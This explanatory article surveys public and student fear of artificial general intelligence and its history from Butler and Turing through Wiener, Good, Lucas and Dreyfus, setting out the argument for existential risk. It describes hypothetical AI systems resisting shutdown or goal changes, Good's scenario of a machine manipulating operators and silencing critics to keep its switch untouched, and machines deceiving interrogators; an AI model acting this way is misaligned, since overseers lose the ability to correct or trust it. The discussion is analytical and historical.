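# Fear of artificial general intelligence among philosophy students and the public, and its history

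## What people fear when they fear general artificial intelligence

Fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the worry that a machine as capable as a human being, or far more capable, could harm humanity or end it. For a long time this worry appeared mostly in novels, plays and the occasional essay by a scientist. In the spring of 2011 Geoff Anders, who taught philosophy to undergraduates, spent three sessions with each of two classes trying to persuade them that AGI would soon cause human extinction. *AGI threat persuasion study* (Anders, 2011) reported that the students afterwards expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact than they had before. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

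James Barrat and Ben Goertzel surveyed participants in a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, and about 85% of the sixty who answered thought the technology would benefit humankind, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. People can hold that hope and still be concerned, though, and being "somewhat concerned" in a poll is much weaker than expecting extinction soon. Comparing philosophy students with the public requires knowing which machine people have in mind, why they expect harm from it, and what they mean by a word like "concerned."

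### The machine and the risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human, though definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists this among definitions that fail. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tries to measure this by scoring ten equally weighted mental abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with a zero for storing new long-term memories.

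Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. The paper checked this claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the claim held only under the family based on task performance. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so this is only a worked example. Still, it shows that two people who both fear "AGI" may be picturing different machines, one already on their phones and the other decades away.

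Many people who fear AGI fear it chiefly as the stage before superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* uses a slightly weaker definition, a system that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. AGI is supposed to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid series of improvements.

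An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. A war that killed millions would not qualify if the survivors recovered.

### The argument in four steps

Writers on the subject have put the case for danger in many ways. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, judges that its basic thrust has stayed fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reason to take power away from humans. In plain steps:

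1. People can build machines with the intellectual abilities of a capable human, or greater ones.
2. Those machines may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. They would be able to resist correction.
4. The result could be catastrophic.

The first step can be a weaker claim than it sounds. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out Carlsmith's premises, and the one about capability concerns only tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. A system that beat the best humans at those would satisfy it even if it wrote poor poetry. Carlsmith also doesn't think the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, so doubting an intelligence explosion is not enough to reject it.

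Step two rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a car's navigation system can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver means to rob, and a better system finds both routes faster but is no more selective about destinations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this kind of skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, and he imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

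Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, not how likely engineers are to produce a machine with a bad goal. To address that likelihood, he needs his further claim that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. If this is right, even a machine that only counts sand could come into conflict with people. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anybody cares about tax returns for their own sake, but people with quite different ambitions file them because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly all those ambitions. Similarly, a system with a goal for next year is more likely to reach it if it is still running then and nobody has changed the goal.

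The system would have a reason to avoid being switched off or having its goal changed, the two ordinary ways of correcting a machine, even if it neither feared death nor wanted power. Bostrom presents this as a tendency with exceptions. An agent might, for instance, change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Step three also requires the ability to resist, which has to come from step one. A system better than people at strategy and persuasion might get its way against people who want to stop it.

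The fourth step, in Carlsmith's version, is that systems of this kind permanently take power from all of humanity. That loss is itself the existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone dies, and the argument doesn't assume that the systems hate humans.

### Where the objections strike

Some sceptics reject step one because they expect present methods of building AI to stall. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues instead that human intelligence is not general, so "human-level general intelligence" describes nothing. This objection weakens the case for the term more than the case for the danger, because the alternative named in the paper's title is still superhuman, and Carlsmith's premise does not require a general machine.

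A more philosophical objection to step two is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved by them, a machine could be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Engineers have a more practical objection to the same step, which is that they choose what they build. Commenters pressed this point in *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a discussion of Anders's study on the web forum LessWrong. One of them observed that almost any string of characters is gibberish, but it does not follow that books are gibberish. The same commenter pointed out that the case for danger therefore needs a reason to think that good goals are very hard to write and that a first attempt will almost certainly fail. Others replied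 that programmers test and repair their work, and that early machines will be too stupid to do much harm. Much of the disagreement over step two is about whether the builders will be able to try again if their first attempt fails.

The objection that people could switch an AI off applies to step three. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examines the reasoning of people who differ about AI risk and finds four speakers who hold that humans can oversee AI systems, unplug them or shut them down, much as societies already restrain other powerful agents with safeguards and laws. Three more held that the real danger is losing control, not intelligence itself, and that people can keep control. These numbers are too small to show how common the views are. Anyone who accepts instrumental convergence will answer that a capable system would have worked to keep people away from the switch, or to keep them from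 wanting to use it.

Other speakers in that study accepted that machines could escape their makers' control but still expected no disaster, so they objected to step four. Some thought an indifferent or curious AI would leave humanity alone or even preserve it. Some thought defensive AI systems would be at least as clever as any attacker, so advanced machines would hold each other in check. The first argument is weaker, since an indifferent machine could still take resources that people need to live. The second depends on a guess about how evenly ability would be spread among the machines.

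People often respond to this argument by saying that the real danger is bad people using AI. That may be true, but the four steps may be true as well. The response describes a different fear, which is also common. Quinnipiac University found 52% of respondents more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more worried about autonomous AI agents, so some of the public concern about AI and survival probably has little to do with the four steps.

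Some experts have not encountered the argument either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the argument may make people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people go and read about it.

### Five things called fear

"Fear" in this field can mean an emotion, such as unease or dread, or a probability estimate. People in AI circles use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A researcher can give such an estimate without feeling afraid. When AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for a figure, half of those who replied gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

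These figures call for caution. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in that survey and argued that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. Comparing different people's estimates is also risky. *Existential risk from AI survey results* warns that most published estimates define the outcome differently or carry different caveats.

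A third sense of fear is priority, or how important a person considers the danger compared with other concerns. The best evidence that people can think the danger likely without giving it high priority is a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. The title's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter whose top two issues are prices and health care may still care a great deal about AI and rank it third.

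People can also support restrictions on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, released a poll in 2025 in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Someone could agree with that out of ordinary caution about an untested product, without feeling dread or having a high p(doom).

The last kind of fear leads people to change how they live, by choosing a different career or course of study, or by giving their evenings to a campaign. It requires the most sacrifice and is the hardest to detect in a poll. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) offers at most an indirect hint of it. In June 2026, 79% of voters felt that they controlled the technology in their lives, the same share as nearly thirty years earlier.

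Imagine a nurse of forty who answers a question on each.

| Sense of fear | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | How worried do you feel about AI from day to day? | Hardly at all |
| Stated probability | How likely is AI to cause human extinction this century? | 20% |
| Priority | Which two public issues matter most to you? | Hospital staffing and rents |
| Policy | Should companies have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it? | Yes, strongly |
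| Way of living | What have you done differently because of this risk? | Nothing |

Her answers don't conflict. She thinks the danger is real, she sees nothing she could do about it before Monday's shift, and saying yes to a law takes no effort. A journalist who saw only the second row could describe her as terrified, and one who saw only the third could describe her as indifferent. Other students show the opposite pattern, putting the chance at 1% but lying awake over it.

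The distinction matters most when someone claims that fear has grown, or that a lesson or a headline caused it. Answers may change on one row of the table but not on the others. They may also change because people sense what the researcher hopes to hear, which is called a demand effect. To separate the effect of a lesson from other causes, researchers use a control group of participants who do not get the lesson. A stricter comparison would be with participants who were taught about some other supposed threat instead.

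### Can it think, and would it be dangerous?

Throughout the history of the subject, people have asked whether a machine can think and whether a capable machine would be dangerous. Whether a machine must think before it can be dangerous depends largely on what "think" means. If thinking means doing intellectual work well, the first question is close to step one of the argument. If it means understanding something or having conscious experience, it is not part of any of the four steps.

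Bostrom allows that a very intelligent machine could be built so differently from us that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, records that the mathematician I. J. Good had already pictured a "zombie world" in 1970, in which machines had replaced people and no consciousness remained. A philosopher who denies that any machine will ever think can therefore still have good reason to fear one, while another can accept that machines think and expect them to be harmless.

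In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a practical test, the imitation game. On Aguilera Briones's reading, he did so because the concept of thinking was hard to define. In 1951 Turing wrote that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which begins in 1863, includes the 1951 text but omits the 1950 paper because that paper concerns only whether AI is possible.

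## The first public alarms about thinking machines, 1863 to 1970

The idea that machines would take over from people appeared in a newspaper long before any philosophy course covered it. On 13 June 1863 the Press, in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who spent four years in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, and in late 1862 the Press published his dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of Darwin's theory.

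In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler described the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life. Machines had improved enormously since then, and people were now giving them the power to regulate themselves, which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. Because people keep wanting better machines, they breed their own successors, without any machine having to plan it. In the course of ages, people would find themselves the inferior race. *AI Risk & Opportunity* also quotes Butler's remedy, an immediate war to the death in which people should destroy every machine of every sort.

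Butler may not have meant this seriously. Taken literally, his remedy would apply even to pulleys, and when he returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), he wrote a satire. He also gave no reason why people could not stop improving machines at a level that suited them. Alan Turing and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener nevertheless cited him when they later discussed machines overtaking people. In the meantime, the idea continued to appear in fiction, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill all but one human.

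### Electronic brains in the newspapers

The American public first heard of ENIAC, a large electronic computer, on 14 February 1946. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, called the announcement "the press conference that shook the world" and considered how it affected the public's view of computers. That October, newspapers around the world reported a speech by Viscount Mountbatten. He said that scientists thought it possible to build an electronic brain that would do some of the human brain's work. He also said that engineers were designing machines to exercise choice and judgement, and even to play rather mediocre chess.

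Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* recounts reactions to early computers that ranged from delight to horror. Maurice Wilkes predicted that his computer, EDSAC, might make sensational discoveries in physics and astronomy and even solve philosophical problems too complicated for people. Newspapers also carried warnings that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control", and that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". When a pilot model of Turing's computer, ACE, went on public display, the press called it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

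The American news magazine Time put another early computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover in January 1950 with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" History News Network's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* says that Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet Literary Gazette, responded that May with a scornful article about the American fascination with thinking machines. Agapov wrote that capitalists dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers, who might refuse orders, with robots that never would. He objected to machines that obeyed too well, which is nearly the opposite of fearing a monster in control.

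The Oxford University Press piece picks out striking phrases to show that today's alarm about AI is not new, but it doesn't count the articles that took a calmer view, so it is hard to tell how typical the frightened ones were. Some of the phrases are also about work and status rather than existential risk. One newspaper, for example, expected people to end up as "moronic button-pushers". Journalists did not invent the comparison with the brain, however. According to Communications of the ACM, many people in early computing regarded the modern computer as a thinking machine.

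Turing predicted in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", that machines would at some stage take control. He expected them to surpass people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In a broadcast the same year, he said that people might keep the machines in their place, for instance by cutting the power when it mattered, but that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" all the same.

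Wilks (2019) quotes this passage as a warning in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* Oxford University Press reads it as a joke, because Turing mentioned *Erewhon* and added that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. He also called the prospect remote, and in 1952 he thought a computer would need at least 100 years to pass his test. The tone is certainly playful, but Turing also said that the danger could "give us anxiety", and people often joke about things they expect to happen. The harm he described in the broadcast was a loss of rank, which people would suffer even if they could still turn the machines off.

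### Wiener on speed and purpose

In 1949, The New York Times asked Norbert Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for an essay on the coming machine age. He had published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines, the year before. An editor rejected his first draft, then asked him to combine it with his second, and Wiener gave up. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the surviving draft, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask them to, rather than what people ought to ask.

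He worked this out properly ten years later, in a lecture on 27 December 1959 to a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, which the journal *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from a belief that Wiener attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always remain under human control.

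Wiener's counterexample was a computer that played checkers. The simplest kind of program scores every possible move, using fixed weights for such things as pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review earlier games. It finds the weights that best fit the games won, as opposed to those lost or drawn, and then uses those weights. Wiener reported that such a machine could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of this. The programmer had chosen the factors and the rule for learning but not the final weights, so the machine's play could surprise him.

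Wiener also worried about the speed of machines. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, understand anything their machines do, but understanding takes time, and a machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can brake. A machine can therefore be dangerous without being cleverer than people, as long as it acts faster than they can follow.

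An off switch does not help someone who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the muscles may be healthy but no longer send signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stay upright. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt making bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

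Wiener expected machines to carry out requests literally, as magic does in stories like W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In that story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son, who has just died in factory machinery. Wiener argued that if nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, people need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire".

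He thought the conclusion mattered most for war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because too few people would survive to use the results, so engineers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

Wiener's argument shares much with the modern four-step argument but needs fewer assumptions. It also involves machines with goals that nobody intended and a failure to correct them, but the correction fails because people are slow, not because the machine resists. This makes the argument easier to accept but also narrower, since it applies only where an action is both fast and hard to undo. The bottle factory is a poor example of this because six months is long enough for someone to check the warehouse.

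Wiener made a second argument in the same lecture, without clearly separating it from the first. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have governed the Romans who owned them, and concluded that as machines improve, the takeover Butler foresaw comes nearer. The slave analogy suggests a machine with wishes of its own, which the monkey's paw never had. This argument was also the more alarming one for a newspaper, and one headline about Wiener read "Machines That Think Held Evil".

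### Does Samuel's reply answer him?

Wiener's example was relevant to the work of Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him. Science published Samuel's reply on 16 September 1960. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

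Samuel's reply is a reasonable answer to the passage about slaves. The Greek slave got the better of his master because he wanted things that his master did not, and if a machine wants nothing, the comparison fails. The reply also answers anyone who imagined a computer rebelling out of resentment.

Samuel's reply is much weaker against Wiener's argument about purpose. That argument doesn't require a machine with a will, because the trouble with the monkey's paw is that it grants exactly what the man asks for. Samuel even concedes part of the point when he mentions subsidiary intentions. If an engineer tells a factory's control system to maximise output, and it orders more glass and rents more storage, it has derived those aims faithfully from his, but he may still be horrified by how much it spends.

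The claim that nothing comes out which has not gone in can also mean two things. It can mean that a program's results follow from its instructions and data, or that the programmer knows what those results will be. The first is true, but it doesn't imply the second. Every theorem in a geometry textbook follows from a handful of axioms, yet mathematicians still had to work to find the theorems. Samuel's claim is reassuring only if programmers can foresee what their instructions will lead to, and his own program had beaten him at checkers.

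Samuel had no real answer to Wiener's point about speed either. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation of why the program won. Samuel said it used no methods beyond human understanding, but could do in seconds a plodding analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to show that the machine was not superior to man, though Wiener's argument starts from the same difference in speed.

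Neither man seems to have changed the other's mind. Many years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on one of Wiener's papers, Samuel wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good added an argument about what happens when machines design machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which many writers date to 1965, grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he completed the published version in May 1964. Its opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, so Good was not writing to raise an alarm.

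Good's inference is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
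5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The second step is hard to dispute. The third is plausible because, although Good did not say so, a machine that is a much better designer than the people who designed it should be able to improve on their work. The weak point is that Good compared the machine with any single person. A large organisation might have needed twenty years to build it, and a machine cleverer than each of the engineers would not necessarily be cleverer than all of them working together with their laboratories.

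The fourth step needs a premise missing from the list. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and each machine designs a successor that scores 10% higher. The scores run 100, 110, 121, and the twenty-fifth successor scores more than 1,000. If instead the first improvement is 10 points and each later one is half the size of the one before, the scores run 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120. Every machine in both series designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but only the first series looks like an explosion. Even that growth would be slow if each design took a decade. Gizmodo has called the argument a "simple and elegant proof", which is too generous, although the missing premise may well be true.

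The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to this distinction in 1949. He suggested that below a critical level of complexity, machines that build machines produce only simpler ones. Above that level, the process could "become explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself. He was describing where an explosion might start, but again this left open how long the gains would continue.

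The proviso about control is odd because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which helps only if it already answers them honestly. Good had been more direct in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said then that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how.

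By 1970 Good was taking the difficulty more seriously. Some people had suggested that operators could just cut the power, and Good described how a clever machine might get round them. It could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could make its opponents look ridiculous and, if necessary, have them imprisoned. The switch fails in Wiener's lecture because nobody knows in time that they should use it, whereas Good's machine makes sure that nobody uses it. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. He also called for an association to study the question and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

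In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that rivalry between nations would lead governments to put a superhuman machine in charge, answering the objection that people would never do so. Any country that spent a fortune on such a machine would want its advice on major decisions, and the advice would be good only if the machine had all the information. Countries that took this step would dominate those that held back. In Cade's account, governments hand over control one after another because each fears the others will do it first, rather than losing it through an accident or a revolt.

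### Obedient tools and awesome machines

Penn State describes research by a scholar named Yood on how the image of a mechanical brain helped people understand the computer but also made them anxious about it. In one cartoon of the time, a furious boss tells an employee that nobody pays him to think, because the firm has an electronic brain for that. The business-machine industry, which had a commercial reason to calm people down, responded with a public relations campaign and testimony before Congress, mainly to counter the fear that computers destroyed jobs.

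The fear that machines would take over the world also drew replies. A 1960 newspaper headline reported that IBM's experts saw no such threat from electronic brains. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience of social scientists that the new field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and that people ought in all justice to hand some perplexing problems over to machines. These replies presented the computer as a tool that does as it is told, which was comforting to anyone worried about a rebellious computer. But the obedience that the companies were advertising was what worried Wiener in his argument about purpose.

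Samuel was confident even though he expected computers to become very capable. He told Burck that within about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. He also expected programs that would instruct one machine to design and build a second, more powerful one. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but it did not alarm Samuel. He thought people would first have to understand how such a thing is done, and that this understanding would keep them in control.

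He admitted one exception. Engineers might someday copy the brain's network of cells, and the result could act independently of its makers. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate by others that the parts alone, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection, would cost more than $1 quintillion. The figures in his own article don't support this. With about 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each, the total is roughly $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, it is about $1 trillion, a millionth of the estimate. Samuel's exception now looks more relevant than his reassurance, since today's leading AI systems are networks of adjustable connections, though not copies of a brain.

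Burck was optimistic about computers, but he took the public's fears seriously enough to sort them. Some people feared mass unemployment. Others feared that computers would become so intelligent that most human beings would sink to a humiliating position. Another fear was that people would hand over moral and social decisions because the machine's answers looked so neat. Johnson and Kobler, whose article in Science Burck discussed, had warned about this last danger, and also about military computers that react before the officers in charge have time to judge. Burck thought they assumed the worst of everybody. He pointed out that a company that let a machine do its thinking would soon lose business to a smarter competitor. This is a fair reply for companies, but it does little to address the military case, where the competitor is another country with a fast computer.

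The psychologist Ulric Neisser gave Burck a different reason to worry. He said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He thought a computer would be risky in high office because it pursues only the problem in front of it, whereas a person has many motives at once and can usually be relied on to notice when a plan has become absurd. Many newspapers of the 1940s had assumed instead that the danger would come from machines becoming too much like people, or better than them.

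The best evidence of what ordinary people thought of all this comes from a survey of about 1963. Robert S. Lee published the results in "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution" (Public Opinion Quarterly, 1970). He found two separate beliefs among the American public, that the computer is a useful tool that benefits humanity and that it is an "awesome thinking machine".

Because the beliefs were separate, Lee could infer little about whether people were in awe of computers from whether they thought them useful, and many people could hold both views. An advertisement from the industry's campaign may therefore convince a man that computers are useful in an office but leave him just as uneasy about a machine that thinks. However, awe is not the same as fear of catastrophe, and a single survey cannot show whether unease was rising or falling.

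Specialists also disagreed about the danger. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were roughly divided between calling the risk of a machine takeover negligible and calling it substantial, while far fewer called it overwhelming, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Donald Michie, who reported the poll, gave few details of how it was done, and it is unclear whether he ran it himself.

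## Why philosophy courses asked whether machines can think, and not whether they are dangerous

The computer scientists who answered the 1972 poll disagreed about whether machines might take over. A philosophy student that year could finish a course on machine intelligence without discussing this, because such courses were mostly about whether a machine can think. That focus came largely from one paper Alan Turing published in the philosophy journal Mind.

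### Turing's game and the dreadful consequences

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. He did not want to settle the original question by studying how people use the word "think", since a Gallup poll could then answer it. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

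In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. The error may be deliberate, because Turing wrote later in the paper that a machine playing well would make mistakes on purpose so that perfect arithmetic did not give it away. A machine has to deceive people to win this game, though Turing drew no lesson about safety from that.

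In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. His friend Robin Gandy said Turing intended the paper more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy, because he wanted philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

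Much of the paper answers nine objections, one of which is about fear. Turing called it the "Heads in the Sand" objection. It says that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He thought most people who considered the matter felt this way, especially intellectuals, because they base their belief in human superiority on the power of thought. He didn't consider the argument substantial enough to refute. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls.

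Turing was right that dreading the consequences of thinking machines is no reason to believe they are impossible, since dreadful things can happen. But he did not examine the objection's other claim, that the consequences would be dreadful. A student who learned the objection from his 1950 paper would learn that fear is a bad reason to deny that machines could think, but not whether there was anything to be afraid of. Turing took up that question in a talk and a broadcast in 1951, but philosophers did not reprint those.

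Anyone who had read Wiener or Good could have seen a danger in parts of Turing's 1950 paper. Turing expected people to make an intelligent machine by teaching a simpler one, as they teach a child, and he remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He also asked whether a machine could respond to one idea with many more, as a creative mind does, and compared this to an atomic pile above its critical size, in which one disturbance sets off others until the pile is destroyed. However, Turing used these passages to answer people who said that machines can only do what we order them to do.

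### What the anthologies contained

The best evidence of what students read in the 1960s is *Minds and Machines*, a short anthology that Alan Ross Anderson edited in 1964. None of its eight papers is about whether thinking machines would be dangerous. Anderson opened with Turing and included J. R. Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), which argues from mathematical logic that minds are not machines. Michael Scriven wrote about the mechanical concept of mind, Keith Gunderson about the imitation game, and Hilary Putnam about whether the puzzles of mind and body would also arise for a machine. Paul Ziff argued that robots could not have feelings, J. J. C. Smart replied to him, and Ninian Smart added another paper on robots.

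Kenneth Sayre and Frederick Crosson had reprinted Lucas's paper the year before in *The Modeling of Mind*, so editors were already settling on the same texts. An anthology shows only what its editor chose to reprint, and a lecturer could have spent an hour on Wiener even if the anthology left him out. But students writing essays from the assigned reading would have found plenty about robots' feelings and almost nothing about what robots might do to people.

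### Lucas and the unprovable formula

Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a look back at his earlier paper, explained that he had written it in the wake of Turing's and wanted to show that minds were not Turing machines, the mathematician's idealised computers. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. The argument goes as follows:

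1. Take any formal system that is consistent, meaning that it never yields a contradiction, and strong enough for simple arithmetic.
2. Gödel's method produces a formula in that system which amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system".
3. If the system could prove the formula, there would be a contradiction. The system therefore cannot prove it, which is just what the formula states, so the formula is true.
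4. A person who follows this reasoning can see that the formula is true.
5. A machine is a physical version of a formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic there is a truth that it cannot produce and a person can see.
6. No machine is therefore a complete model of the mind.

Turing had answered an argument of this kind eleven years earlier. He agreed that every such machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting them all, since another may be cleverer. An undated University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, covers Lucas's paper from Anderson's anthology and lists among the premises the implausible claim that "Minds have no limit on their abilities".

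In his own paper in Anderson's collection, Putnam made the sharper reply that a person can prove only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To prove the formula itself, the person must know that the system is consistent, which may be impossible for a complicated machine. C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" illustrates Whiteley's point. Everybody except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that their minds are of a different kind from his.

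*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if Lucas were right, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. The first step in the argument for danger could still hold, because the missing ability is recognising one peculiar truth of arithmetic for each machine. A system could plan a war or talk its way past a guard without that ability. Lucas also allowed that people might someday build something with a mind of its own, though he declined to call it a machine.

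### Dreyfus at the racetrack

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. He later recalled that students from the artificial intelligence laboratory came to his course on Heidegger and taunted him, saying that philosophers had spent two thousand years in their armchairs without understanding the mind and that the laboratory was now succeeding where they had failed. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field.

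*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared what researchers had promised with what they had done. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus reported that the chess program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Another program's geometry proof, celebrated as new, dated from about AD 300. Newspapers later distorted the chess story, reporting that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old.

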